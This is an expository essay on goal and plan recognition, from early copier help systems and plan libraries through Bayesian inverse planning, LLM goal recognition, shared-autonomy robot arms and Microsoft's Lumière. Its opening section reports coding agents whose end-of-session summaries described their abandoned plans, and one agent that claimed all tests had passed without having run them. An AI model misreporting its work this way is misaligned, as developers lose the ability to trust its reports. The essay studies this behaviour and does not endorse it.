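The researchers think this fits Suchman's view of plans. It also fits Vera and Simon's, because a strategy is supposed to change with circumstances, and here a computer program was changing it. The log can't show whether the plan caused the steps the agents did carry out.

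The summaries bear on another of Suchman's claims, which is that people describe their actions afterwards as more orderly and planned than they were. For each session, the researchers calculated a "repair index":

repair = (overlap of summary and plan − overlap of summary and log) ÷ length of summary

The overlap is the longest series of step types that appears in the same order in both records. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, write code and run it. It reads the file, writes code and then writes more, but its summary describes reading, writing and running. The summary shares three steps with the plan and two with the log, so the index is 1/3. A positive number means the summary is closer to the plan than to what happened.

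The index was higher in sessions where the agent departed further from its plan (rank correlation 0.55). Part of this correlation follows from how the index is calculated. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything its summary shares with the plan must also be in the log, so the index can't be above zero. The sessions with the largest departures are more informative, because the formula doesn't force the index to be positive there. In those sessions, the summaries generally resembled the abandoned plan more than the actions. However, the measure is coarse, because a typical summary contained only four claims.

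The summaries also mentioned only about one action in eleven. A developer who reads only the summary is in a similar position to the woman at the copier when she read on the screen that the copies had been made. In one session, the agent reported in its summary that all tests had passed. According to the log, it had searched the test files but never run them.

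## How does a program calculate a likely goal from actions?

Bluebonnet got its user's goal from a form and never calculated how probable that goal was. A program that has only actions to go on needs the likelihoods in Bayes' rule, which are how probable those actions would be if the person had each goal. Either the designer writes down in advance how people pursue each goal, or the program works this out by planning towards each goal itself.

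### Matching actions to recipes

The older approach uses a plan library, a stored collection of recipes that each list the steps to a goal. The program looks for recipes that contain the actions it has observed.

Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, in *The plan recognition problem* (1978), based BELIEVER, an early program for inferring goals from actions, on how people do it. *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue* (Blaylock, 2001) describes their experiment, in which they told people about a series of actions and stopped now and then to ask what the actor was trying to do. People gave a single answer even when the actions fitted many. They kept it vague if they lacked details ("John is getting something to eat") and replaced it if a later action ruled it out.

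BELIEVER also worked with one hypothesis at a time. This was an expected plan, stored as a graph of which actions make others possible, and the program matched each new action to a place in the graph. When an action didn't fit, a set of rules generated possible revisions to the plan. According to Blaylock, the researchers neither defined nor implemented the next step, choosing one of these revisions. That left out much of the problem, since the same actions usually fit several plans. Most later systems start with many hypotheses and discard them as evidence comes in, although people don't seem to work that way.

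Kautz, at first with James Allen, developed a rule for choosing between explanations. His program treats its library of activities as complete and looks for the smallest number of them that accounts for everything observed. Kautz compares this to diagnosing a patient with the fewest diseases that would explain the symptoms. The program infers robbery from the gun and the bank because that one activity accounts for both. If robbery is ruled out, the smallest remaining explanation has two activities, so the program infers that the person is hunting and also cashing a cheque.

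Counting activities is a crude way to judge plausibility, and Robert Goldman and Eugene Charniak replaced it with probabilities. *Dynamic Construction of Belief Networks* (1990) describes their program Wimp3, which reads stories and builds a belief network, a diagram in which each node is a statement that may be true and each arrow shows that one statement directly affects the probability of another. For the sentence "Jack went to the liquor-store", the network has the words at the bottom, the things they refer to above them, and a plan to buy liquor at the top.

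The program builds this network one word at a time, and it needs a way to leave things out because the network could otherwise grow forever. After reading "liquor-store", it adds the hypothesis that the word refers to a shop. This is plausible enough to keep, so it adds the hypothesis that Jack plans to buy liquor there. "Went" can also mean "died", but the grammar of the sentence rules that out, so the program doesn't add hypotheses about what killed Jack.

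In *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life*, Charniak and Goldman (1989) observe that people jump to conclusions more readily in stories than in life, and trace this to a single prior, the probability that two things are the same. Suppose a man picks up a rope, and one of the plans in the program's library needs a rope. In a story, his rope is probably the one the plan needs, because the author had some reason to mention it. In life, a match is less likely because there are many other ropes. The program reads events as a story when this prior is high and becomes more cautious as it is lowered.

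Bluebonnet in effect treated every sensor signal as relevant to the plan. Fikes had the program check the document handler because its position mattered to the plan, so the program treated any movement of the handler as part of the plan. But the users who pushed it back down were only looking for the cover.

People also pursue several plans at once and change course when somebody helps them. Goldman, Geib and Miller (1999), in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, based their model on how a person carries out plans so that it could handle interleaved plans and interventions by other agents. This matters for an assistant because its help affects the actions it observes next.

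A program can only recognise the plans in its library, however good its probabilities are. Kautz says that his method suits stereotyped behaviour, where someone can list every way of achieving a goal beforehand. Using one library for everybody also means assuming that every agent's knowledge of how to plan is "valid and complete", as *Plan Recognition For Intelligent Interfaces* (1988) puts it. *Assimilation in Plan Recognition via Truth Maintenance with Reduced Redundancy* (1990) says that systems with a fixed set of plans "simply fail" when they encounter a new one.

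### Letting a planner write the recipes

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the plan library with a description of the available actions, including what each one requires and changes. The method also uses the starting state and a list of possible goals, so an ordinary planning program can work out how to reach each goal. A goal stays on the list if at least one of its best plans, usually those with the fewest steps, includes the observed actions in the right order.

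In one example, someone is rearranging a pile of six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". They take T off A, take R off E, and pick T up. From the starting pile, the shortest plan for each word takes 14 moves. If the plan has to include the three observed moves, "tray" still takes 14 but the other two words take more, so the program infers that the word is "tray" without needing a stored recipe for spelling it.

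In larger tests with about 20 possible words, a tenth of the moves (roughly one move) narrowed the list to about ten words, and half of the moves narrowed it to about two. The exact calculation took around 20 minutes per puzzle, while an approximate version took a third of a second. The approximate version's list of remaining words overlapped with the exact one by 74% to 94%, depending on the number of moves observed.

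The weakness of this test is that it assumes perfect efficiency. A person who takes one unnecessary step may be following no cheapest plan for any goal, in which case the program rules out everything, including what they actually want. The test also can't rank the goals that survive. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), Ramírez and Geffner therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a difference in cost:

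Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

Here c(G, O) is the cost of the cheapest plan for goal G that includes the observed actions O, and c(G, not O) is the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. They turn the difference into a likelihood like this:

P(O | G) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(β × Δ(G, O)))

The positive constant β controls how strongly a difference in cost affects the likelihood. If the two plans cost the same, the likelihood is one half. It falls towards 0 if the observed actions are a detour on the way to G, and rises towards 1 if avoiding them would require a detour. The program runs the planner twice for each goal, then combines the likelihoods with the priors by Bayes' rule.

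Comparing the observed actions with their absence can separate goals that the 2009 test can't, because that test checks only whether the actions make the route to a goal longer. Suppose a person can move only forward, back, left or right, and her possible destinations are straight ahead, ahead to the left, and ahead to the right. She takes a step forward. That doesn't lengthen the route to any of the three, so the 2009 test can't separate them. But if she wanted to go to the left or right destination, she could have started with a sideways step and still taken a shortest route. Only the shortest route to the destination straight ahead has to start with a step forward, so that destination becomes the most probable.

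The researchers show how this handles inefficient routes using a walker on a grid with six possible destinations. A straight step has length 1 and a diagonal step has length √2. After six steps, the shortest trip to destination A that includes the path so far has a length of about 11.2, while the shortest that avoids it has a length of about 8.1, a difference of about 3.2 before rounding. For destination C the difference is only 0.8. If β is 1, the likelihoods are about 0.04 for A and 0.30 for C, so with equal priors C is more than seven times as probable as A. The walker is really taking a roundabout route to E, which becomes clearly the most probable destination only after step 11. The 2009 test would have ruled out all six destinations.

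In trials on six kinds of problem, the true goal was among the top-ranked ones whenever the program saw at least half of the actions and used exact costs. However, the actions came from computer-generated plans, so the trials don't show how well the method works on people.

The method also uses only the best plan of each type. If four equally good plans reach a goal and only one includes the observed actions, the formula gives a likelihood of one half, though one quarter would be more sensible. A more serious restriction for a help system is that the method assumes both the person and the observer know the starting state completely.

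Planning is the more general of the two approaches. The designer has to list the goals and describe the actions correctly, but doesn't have to think of every route to a goal. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016) shows how to translate a plan library into a planning problem, so a designer who has a good library can still use it.

### Assuming that people choose fairly well

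Baker and colleagues developed a similar method independently in their 2009 paper on inverse planning, as a theory of what people do when they watch each other. They score each step separately, where Ramírez and Geffner compare whole plans. The probability that a person with goal G takes action a is:

P(a | G) = e^(β × V(a, G)) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all available actions)

V(a, G) is the value of action a, which is minus the total effort the person can expect to spend reaching goal G if she starts with a. She is therefore more likely to take actions that lead to the goal with less effort, but she may take any action.

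In this formula, β is the rationality parameter. When β is 0, she chooses at random and her actions give no information about her goal. As β increases, she takes the best action more reliably. If one step is better than another by one unit of cost, she is about 1.6 times as likely to take it when β is 0.5, and about 7.4 times as likely when β is 2. An observer who assumes a high β can therefore reach a conclusion after very few actions, but one careless step may make that conclusion wrong. Assuming a low β means the observer needs more actions, but one careless step is less likely to mislead it.

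Designers of earlier probabilistic systems had to supply the probability of each action for each goal, or estimate it from a large collection of recorded behaviour. With this formula, the program can calculate that probability for a situation that nobody has recorded.

Not every odd action is careless, though. The paper opens with a woman walking down the street who stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, have changed her mind, or have just finished an errand such as posting a letter. The researchers built a version of their model for each explanation. In the first, the goal is fixed and every detour is an error. In the second, the goal can change. In the third, the person can run one errand on the way to the goal.

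The researchers compared these versions with the judgments of 16 people, who watched short animations of "aliens" moving around a grid with three lettered goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap in it. Each animation paused partway through, and the viewer rated how likely each goal was. Over 99 animations, the version with changing goals matched the average ratings best, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.93 for the version with errands and 0.82 for the one with a fixed goal.

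These numbers are less impressive than they look, because a crude rule reached 0.96 by assuming that the alien was probably going to whichever goal it had last moved towards. That rule requires no memory and hardly any planning, so for most of the animations it made little difference whether viewers were reasoning about plans.

The best evidence that they were comes from a few scenes where the rule fails, in which the alien walks all the way around a wall that has a gap in it. Its latest steps fit goals A and B equally well, so the rule gives them about the same rating. Viewers thought A was nearly twice as likely, because an alien going to B would have gone through the gap several steps earlier.

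In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of each path and then judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. The version with changing goals again did best, at 0.95. The crude rule reached 0.91, and the two versions that assumed one final goal fell below 0.6. People evidently don't insist on explaining everything someone does by one purpose, whereas Kautz's program used a single purpose where it could.

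The conditions were very favourable. The researchers told viewers how the aliens could move and marked the possible goals on the screen. The model also assumed that the alien knew the whole maze, so there were no false beliefs to infer. Baker and colleagues called this a special case and sketched a fuller model in which beliefs depend on what a person can see.

### The single sheet in numbers

A made-up calculation shows what leaving out beliefs would cost at the copier. Suppose a program considers three hypotheses about a user who has asked for copies:

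- A: she has a one-page document.
- B: she has several pages and knows that they go into the document handler together.
- C: she has several pages and thinks they go in one at a time.

The program starts with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. First, a sensor registers a document in the handler. Everyone who wants copies of loose pages puts something there, so this is equally likely under all three hypotheses and the probabilities don't change. Bluebonnet treated this same event as proof that the user had loaded her whole document.

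Next, the user takes the original out and puts another in. A person with a one-page job has little reason to do this, although she might put the same page back to straighten it. Someone who thinks pages go in one at a time will almost certainly do it.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the swap | Prior × likelihood | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one page | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.11 |
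| B: several pages, loaded together | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.07 |
| C: several pages, loaded singly | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.190 | 0.83 |

The last column is the previous column divided by its total, 0.23. C was the least probable hypothesis, but a single event has raised its probability to about 0.83. The program could now display a message that all the pages go in together.

Now suppose the designer never thought of C. The priors for A and B, scaled up to add to 1, are 0.625 and 0.375. The swap has a likelihood of 0.05 under both, so the division leaves them unchanged. The sensor worked and the arithmetic is correct, but the user's most informative action has not changed the program's probabilities.

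Without C, the products add up to only 0.05, which means the swap was improbable under everything on the list. The division hides this, but a program could keep track of the total and treat a very low one as a sign that its list may be incomplete. It still couldn't tell what was missing, and the total could also be low because the person did something unusual.

Including C matters more than getting its prior right, because leaving it out amounts to giving it a prior of 0, which no number of swaps can raise. If the designer thinks this misunderstanding is rare and gives C a prior of 0.01, one swap raises its probability to about 0.16. A second swap raises it to nearly 0.8, if the program treats the two as independent evidence.

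The hypothesis space needs to contain combinations of goals and beliefs, because adding more goals to the list would not have separated B from C. Both have the same goal, a set of copies of a document with several pages, and they differ only in what the user believes about the copier. A program that plans for the real machine would calculate that her actions are equally efficient under both, and so give them the same likelihood. To get 0.95 for C, it has to plan for the machine the user thinks she is using, which takes one page at a time and on which her behaviour is perfectly efficient.

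### False beliefs and bad planning

Baker and colleagues' later model of the student and the food trucks does this. The student's beliefs are relatively easy to constrain because the model can work out which parking spots he can see from where he is standing. A user's beliefs about a document handler don't depend on her line of sight in this way, since she may be looking straight at it while remembering a different copier.

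People can also make mistakes without having any false beliefs, because they haven't thought far enough ahead. Someone who wants cereal may pour the last of the milk into a bowl without checking the cereal box, then find it empty. An observer who assumes he planned well might conclude that he wanted a bowl of milk.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model this kind of mistake. They assume that a person plans a limited distance ahead, acts, and then plans again, rather than planning perfectly and sometimes slipping. Their program keeps a collection of simulated people, each with a goal and a partly worked-out plan. It gives more weight to those whose plans fit the latest action, and extends the plans only when it observes a new action. It can therefore infer a goal from behaviour that includes backtracking, or even from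 an attempt that can no longer succeed.

This wouldn't be enough to explain the woman with the single sheet, whose plan failed because she had a false belief about the machine. A help system would need to allow for both kinds of mistake, because the man with the milk needs a warning before he pours, while the woman needed to learn how the handler works.

### Asking a language model

Planning methods need a formal description of every action, which takes expertise to write. Language models have learned a lot about how people do things, so they might recognise goals without one. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on four standard sets of planning problems, involving stacked blocks, movement around a campus, deliveries by truck and dock-working robots. However, the prompt included the formal description, along with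 the starting state, the candidate goals and some of the actions in order. It gave no worked examples. The models had to give each goal a score, with the scores adding to 1, and name the goal or goals with the highest.

For comparison, the researchers used a method based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. It scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that have already appeared. The table shows the percentage of problems in which the true goal was among those named.

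| Share of actions shown | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 45 | 59 | 69 | 87 | 99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67 | 69 | 77 | 86 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 37 | 45 | 55 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 32 | 36 | 38 | 45 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 25 |

When few actions are visible, GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, seems to beat the landmark method, partly because it named more goals, an average of 4.9 per problem against the landmark method's 1.3. When all the actions were visible, it named an average of 1.3 and was still nearly always right, so it was clearly using the evidence. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's most advanced model when the researchers ran the test, also improved, but less. Qwen usually named no goal, so we can't tell much from its scores about how well it weighs evidence.

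GPT-4o did no better with the complete plan than with a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it relied on prior knowledge about which goals are likely and failed to update it. On the dock robot problems, even prior knowledge may not have helped. With every action visible, GPT-4o named on average about 1.9 of 7.3 possible goals and included the right one 25% of the time, roughly the same as picking at random.

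The models also wrote explanations, but the required format put these after the scores, so they could not have guided the scores. A user who found an explanation convincing would have little reason to trust the inference more. The researchers found that some explanations contained made-up details.

The test can't show whether a language model would have helped the woman at the copier, because it supplied the candidate goals and used only actions from correct plans. Helping her required thinking of hypothesis C, and a language model trained on thousands of complaints about photocopiers might be quite good at that.

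## What prior knowledge makes inference work in closed domains?

Every method of inferring intent relies on knowledge that somebody supplied before the user acted. Supplying that knowledge is far easier in a closed domain, which is a large part of why inference works there.

To predict where a passenger is going before she presses a button, a lift's program would need a complete list of possible goals. This list is easy to make for a lift that serves only six floors of an office building. But if the owners opened a roof terrace and nobody updated the list, the program would take everyone who wanted the terrace to the wrong floor.

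Base rates supply the priors. If half the people who get into a lift on the ground floor at nine in the morning work on the fourth floor, the fourth is a good first guess. Without base rates, the program has to treat all six floors as equally likely, so it needs stronger evidence to reach a conclusion. This matters more when the list of goals is long, as it is in office software.

The program also needs information about the steps that lead to each goal, because the likelihoods depend on them. Someone going to the basement car park may already have her keys out, but a program without this information can't infer anything from the keys. Such information helps more in some domains than in others. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) attributes its method's results in two test domains, a campus and a kitchen, to the small number of possible goals and to how informative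 the actions were. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, the method found few landmarks for each goal.

The system also needs to know what the user is likely to believe and how skilled they are. A visitor may press 5 in a lift because her accountant's website lists the fifth floor, although the firm moved to the second floor last week. A lift that takes her to the fifth floor has inferred her immediate goal correctly but hasn't helped her reach the accountant. *Planning Responses From High-Level Goals* (Cheikes, 1992) discusses a similar example of Pollack's, in which a computer user wants to stop Ira from reading his mail files and asks how to make them private. A system that assumes his plan will work just gives him the command. But Ira is the system manager and can override the setting, so the user needs to know that too. Skill affects how much the system should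 infer from a single action, because an expert's odd choice is more likely to be deliberate than a beginner's.

Observation needs to be nearly complete. If the lift has only a weight sensor, it can't use the keys as evidence. Gaps can also make the program misinterpret what it does detect. For example, Bluebonnet counted a raised document handler as a step the user had completed, when a colleague had left it up.

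Finally, inference is easier when the user tries to be understood. A passenger who presses 4 is signalling where she wants to go in the one way she knows the lift responds to, which leaves almost nothing to infer. A child who presses all six buttons is much harder to help, because the presses don't show which floor the child wants.

Cheikes describes an experiment that had nearly all of these advantages. Kidd asked ten people to act as experts on configuring a particular computer and answer questions such as whether someone could add 80 megabytes of memory. The rules were complete, the only goal was a valid configuration, and both sides knew the current state of the machine. When the answer was no, the experts also gave the reason 73% of the time. Kidd argued that, for tasks this well defined, a system could give helpful answers without working out the user's goal during the conversation.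 Cheikes was not surprised, given the restrictions, and doubted that simple rules would be enough if the user also wanted to keep the cost down.

### A railway information desk

Around 1980, James Allen and Raymond Perrault tested a program by having it play the clerk at a railway information desk. Their paper *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* describes this as a real setting where conversations are fairly short and serve a limited set of goals. According to Cheikes, the program expected only two goals, boarding a train and meeting one.

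Suppose a passenger asks when the Montreal train leaves. The program's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. She asked for the departure time, so she probably wants to know it. This follows from a general rule that people who do something probably want its effects.
2. A departure time is useful to someone who wants to board the train. Someone meeting a train would need the arrival time.
3. To board, she has to be at the right gate at the right time, so she needs to know the gate as well.
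4. She probably doesn't know the gate, so the answer should include it.

Allen called anything that prevents someone from achieving a goal an obstacle. The passenger's question reveals one obstacle, because she wouldn't ask for the time if she knew it. The program can find the other only by looking through the steps of her plan. Knowledge of those steps is the same kind of knowledge that Bluebonnet had about its copying jobs, but the railway program used it to anticipate what the passenger would need to know.

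Working at an information desk gives the clerk some evidence of what passengers want. In Perrault and Allen's example, a parent leaving a child at a station asks the child, "Do you know when the train leaves?" The parent may want only a yes or no, to be sure the child knows. A stranger who asks a clerk the same question almost certainly wants the time, because people go to information desks for information they lack. Passengers also choose their words so that the clerk will understand what they want. In Perrault and Allen's account, a request can succeed only if the speaker intends the hearer to recognise it as one and thinks the hearer is likely to do so.

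In a closed domain such as a train station, passengers can leave out most of a question and still be understood. Litman and Allen, in *A Plan Recognition Model for Clarification Subdialogues*, analyse a conversation at a Toronto station that began "The eight-fifty to Montreal?" The clerk replied with the gate number, although the passenger had not mentioned a gate or used a verb.

Their program, a successor to the 1980 one, reaches the same interpretation by elimination. It treats the words as a request for an unknown fact about a train leaving for Montreal at 8.50. People usually ask for a fact because they need it for a plan, so the program looks for a plan that depends on a fact about a train. Going to a train fits, since it requires a place and a time. People go to a train to board it or meet it, but they can only meet trains that arrive in Toronto, and this one arrives in Montreal. That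 leaves boarding, which requires the departure time and gate. The passenger has already given the time, so he must want the gate.

Inferring this much from so few words is impressive, but the program could do it mainly because it had only a short list of possibilities to consider. A passenger who had heard that the 8.50 was running late might say the same thing to ask about the time. The program would rule out the time because he had mentioned it, and conclude that he wanted the gate. A human clerk could make this mistake too, but might notice his tone or know that half the trains were late that morning.

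Litman and Allen also acknowledge assuming that people ask appropriate questions. If the passenger is wrong about which train he needs, giving him the gate number will help him board the wrong one.

Identifying the plan doesn't settle how much to tell the passenger, either. The first step in the program's plan for boarding is to buy a ticket, so a passenger without one faces an obstacle. But Cheikes points out that the clerk needn't treat it as her concern, because she and the passenger both understand that she isn't responsible for providing tickets. She might still have to tell him where to buy one. So the program needs knowledge of the clerk's job as well as the passenger's goals.

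A program finds the user's plan by searching through possible explanations, and Cheikes reported in 1992 that nobody had found principles for controlling this search except in small domains. He said the standard technique was to give the program limited knowledge and let it search all of it. The railway desk could therefore show that the reasoning worked, but it was a poor test of whether it would work in a larger domain.

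### Helping before the goal is clear

A program doesn't always need to infer a single goal. Cheikes discusses a proposal by van Beek and Cohen for handling a student who asks whether she can drop Numerical Analysis. She may be afraid of failing, have a timetable clash, or want a more interesting course. The program would first check whether her reason affects the answer, and ask her only if it does. For example, if the deadline for dropping courses has passed, the program should tell her that first, whatever her reason.

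*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) uses a similar idea to help someone control a robot arm. The person steers with joysticks while a program adds its own movements. The possible goals are the objects on the table. The program has the positions of the arm and the objects, so the only unknown is which object the person wants.

As in the inverse planning models, the program assumes that people usually choose efficient movements, and it updates the probability of each object by Bayes' rule as the joysticks move. Earlier systems would typically pick the most probable object and help the person reach it, giving more help as the prediction became more confident. The new method considers all of the objects at once and chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost:

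expected cost of a movement = the sum, over all objects, of P(object) × (the cost of reaching that object after the movement)

Suppose the robot's hand is halfway between two objects, and the program tries to minimize the distance the hand still has to travel. If p is the probability that the person wants the left object, moving 1 cm left saves 1 cm with probability p and adds 1 cm with probability 1 − p. The expected saving is 2p − 1 cm, which is 0.8 cm when p is 0.9. When p is 0.5, the expected saving is zero, so the program should wait. But if both objects are ahead of the hand, moving forward shortens the trip to either one, so the program can help before it has any idea which one the person wants.

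The program has to exclude its own contribution when it calculates the probabilities. If it moved the hand towards the cup and counted that movement as evidence, it would calculate a higher probability that the person wanted the cup, and push harder in that direction. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by using only the person's joystick movements as evidence. These still depend partly on the help, since people react to what the arm does.

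Ten people with experience in robotics, none of whom had used the system before, tested the method by picking up a canteen, a block and a cup from a table. Each person picked up each object once with the new method and once with an older method, called blending, which helped only when the hand was close enough to an object. Half used the new method first. Everyone practised beforehand, and nobody received an explanation of how either method worked.

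People finished faster with the new method (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021), but they leaned towards blending when asked which they preferred. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new method), where 4 meant no preference. With only ten people, this preference was not statistically significant, but it surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found that people liked whatever made them faster. One participant admitted to working a little faster with the new method but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

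Recordings of the participants' movements suggest why opinions differed. Some people who liked the new method let the arm do most of the moving and corrected it only when necessary. One of them never steered in one of the three dimensions, because the arm always moved towards all three objects in that direction anyway. People who preferred blending often steered against the assistance.

For one of these people, the researchers calculated what the program would have done if it had been given the right object from the start. The person would still sometimes have been pushing against the program. Better goal inference would not have solved this problem, because the program had a complete list of goals but a poor model of how this person liked to reach them. The person was nevertheless faster with the new method.

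*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) covers a harder and more useful task, picking up food with a fork. Most people who own robot arms don't try to eat with them because it takes too much effort. The joystick controls only two kinds of movement at a time, so the user has to keep switching between three modes. A camera on the arm found three bites of food on a plate, and the user tried to position the fork above one of them.

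Here the blending method helped only 31% of the time, and took an average of 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to start. The bites were close together, so most of the user's early movements could have been aimed at any of them. The new method could turn the fork to the correct angle and bring it near the plate straight away. Users said this was the most helpful part because it normally took the longest. They were faster with the new method, used the joystick less, and this time preferred it to blending.

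Before each of these trials, users said aloud which bite they wanted, so that the researchers could check whether the users got it. With three bites on a plate, the program could have used that statement instead of inferring the goal. Javdani and colleagues argue that asking users to state their goals won't work in general, because people often choose from a continuous range, such as where to put an object down or how large a bite to cut, and can't specify the goal exactly. They also cite earlier work suggesting that having to state every goal makes collaboration worse.

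In another experiment, a person wrapped boxes while a robot stamped them. The robot had to infer which box the person would take next so that it could work on a different one. With the new method, people waited less and collided with the robot less often than with the older method, but the results for total time were mixed. Once the older method had a confident prediction, it could use better software to plan the arm's movements.

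In all of these experiments, a camera or a researcher could supply a list of goals that matched the user's options. But in an ordinary kitchen, someone might want to push the cup aside to get at the canteen. A program that listed only "pick up the cup" and "pick up the canteen" as goals would probably conclude that they wanted the cup.

### Talking to a copier

PARC returned to the problem of operating copiers almost forty years after Bluebonnet. By then, many office machines had touchscreens instead of buttons, so blind workers could no longer learn the controls by feel. *Conversational User Interfaces for Blind Knowledge Workers* (Dent and Ramea, 2020) describes a program that lets people operate a Xerox machine by talking to it.

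The program covers copying, scanning, faxing and emailing. It leaves out printing because people usually print from a computer that already has software to help them. The machine has nearly a hundred options, such as stapling and printing on both sides, and the program covers about half. These limits restrict what a request can mean. Someone who tells a colleague that a page has to reach Boston by noon might want a courier, but at this machine she can only fax or email it.

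After pressing a large button, the user can give instructions in any order, answer in fragments and ask for several things at once. The program keeps a record of the whole conversation, including the purpose of each remark. It asks for any missing details, then describes the complete job and gets the user's confirmation before starting.

This gives the program a way to detect what the user says and a record of what has already happened, both of which Bluebonnet lacked. A user who asks where the feeder is can get an answer to that question, which happened with Bluebonnet only by luck. If something goes wrong, the program can suggest a remedy she hasn't already tried.

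Dent and Ramea tested the program with people from a group of eleven current and former office workers, most of whom had no functional sight. A researcher read seven situations aloud, and each person attempted tasks based on them. The descriptions left out obvious keywords such as "copy" so that people had to choose their own words. In one situation, the user is organising a meeting for three co-workers and wants to hand out the agenda. The researchers expected a request for three copies, but an organiser who also wants a copy for herself needs four. The program needs only the number of copies, so the user can decide whether to include herself.

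Participants completed tasks, such as scanning and stapling, that they had described beforehand as difficult or slow, or had usually avoided. In the survey afterwards, 82% felt that the program had understood them, and everyone found its prompts easy to follow. About 40% called it repetitive but considered the repeated confirmations a good thing. The study did not directly compare the program with a touchscreen. The text reports nine participants, but the percentages fit eleven, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

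The weaker results concern what users knew about the program. About 60% were frustrated or impatient at some point, and 45% did not know how to ask for help. Dent and Ramea call this a problem of discoverability, meaning that users can't see what a spoken interface can do. Many people don't realise that an office copier may have a stapler, and others ask for things it can't do, because they can't see the full list of functions that the designer has.

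Observation is still incomplete. One participant said she sometimes learns that part of a printed page is missing only when she hands it to someone else. A program that relies on the printer's status reports may not be able to warn her.

### Making goals show sooner

Designers can also change the environment so that people's actions reveal more about their goals. Sarah Keren, Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas introduced this idea in 2014 as goal recognition design. They measure how hard it is to tell goals apart by worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps someone can take on an optimal plan before an observer can be sure of the goal. For two goals, this is the largest number of opening steps that an optimal plan for one can share with an optimal plan for the other.

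A person starts at S in a room five squares wide and four deep, heading for either the left exit, L, or the right exit, R. She can move one square forward, back, left or right.

| L | | | | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | | | |
| | | | | |
| | | S | | |

Both exits are five steps away. If she takes a shortest route and her first step is to the left, she must be going to L. But she could also walk three steps straight ahead before turning at the far wall. Those three steps would fit both exits, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 3.

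A barrier directly in front of S forces her first step sideways, which reveals her goal immediately and reduces the worst-case distinctiveness to 0. Both exits are still five steps away, so the barrier doesn't delay her. A barrier one square further on would be less useful, because she could take one step forward before having to choose.

The calculation depends on people being efficient. If they sometimes take routes up to two steps longer than necessary, the barrier doesn't change the worst case. With or without it, someone could take five steps to reach the middle of the far wall and still turn either way. Few people would walk like this, so an observer using Bayes' rule would still have good reason to expect someone who starts left to leave by the left exit, but could no longer be certain of it.

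Bluebonnet's form required users to describe the job before they did anything to the copier, so it served the same purpose for goals as the barrier does for exits. The list of jobs was also adequate and included the one that the woman with the single sheet wanted.

She revealed her belief about how to load the pages only when she put in page two, after the copier had printed. If the screen had displayed the question "Is the whole document in the handler?" before showing the Start button, her answer could have revealed this belief as early as the form revealed her goal.

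But the designer would have had to know which beliefs to ask about. Fikes could get the possible goals from the copier's functions, but there was no corresponding list of what people might believe about the copier.

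## What happened when Microsoft built goal inference into Office?

Fikes could list every job the copier did, but Microsoft Office was much harder to cover. By the early 1990s, its programs had so many commands that customers wrote in to ask for features the programs already had. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, recalls in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown* that people who got stuck usually went down the hall to ask a colleague who had mastered the software. His team wanted Office to provide that kind of help itself.

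Microsoft Research started a project called Lumière in 1993 with a similar aim. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype for the spreadsheet program Excel, which the researchers first showed to the Office division in January 1994. The Office Assistant, a descendant of the prototype, shipped with Office 97 in January 1997. Most people know the Assistant as Clippy, after its default character, an animated paper clip.

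### Experts in another room

To find out how hard the guessing would be, the researchers first had people do it. They gave Excel users of varying skill a set of spreadsheet tasks and told them that an experimental help system would follow their work and occasionally guess how to help. The advice actually came from Excel experts in a separate room, who could see the user's screen, including typing and mouse movements, but didn't know what the tasks were. Their typed advice appeared on a second monitor beside the user. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study because a hidden person plays the part of the machine.

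The experts could identify what users wanted, but with difficulty. They were typically unsure both of the user's goal and of whether particular advice would be worth giving. Sometimes they were confused for a while before the goal suddenly became clear. A program with the same view of the user and far less knowledge of spreadsheets and people would be unlikely to do better.

Wrong advice could mislead users because they examined it carefully and often took it seriously, even though they knew the system was experimental. Suppose a user wants to add up a column, but the expert thinks she wants to sort it. She reads the expert's advice, wonders whether she should sort the column first, and opens the sorting menu. The expert sees this, becomes more confident in the guess, and sends more advice about sorting. Horvitz and colleagues saw this pattern in their recordings. Much the same thing happened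 at the copier, except that here a human expert took the machine's place.

With practice, the experts offered advice less readily and broke it into small steps. They also began to phrase it conditionally, as in "if you are trying to do x, then...". Users can then see what the expert has assumed and ignore the advice if they have a different goal. The paper gives no count of the experts' wrong guesses, so it shows how bad advice misleads people but not how common it was.

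### From mouse clicks to a probable need

The researchers also learned from the studies to look for signs that a user might need help, such as opening one menu after another, stopping suddenly after a burst of activity, undoing what she has just done, or doing something the long way.

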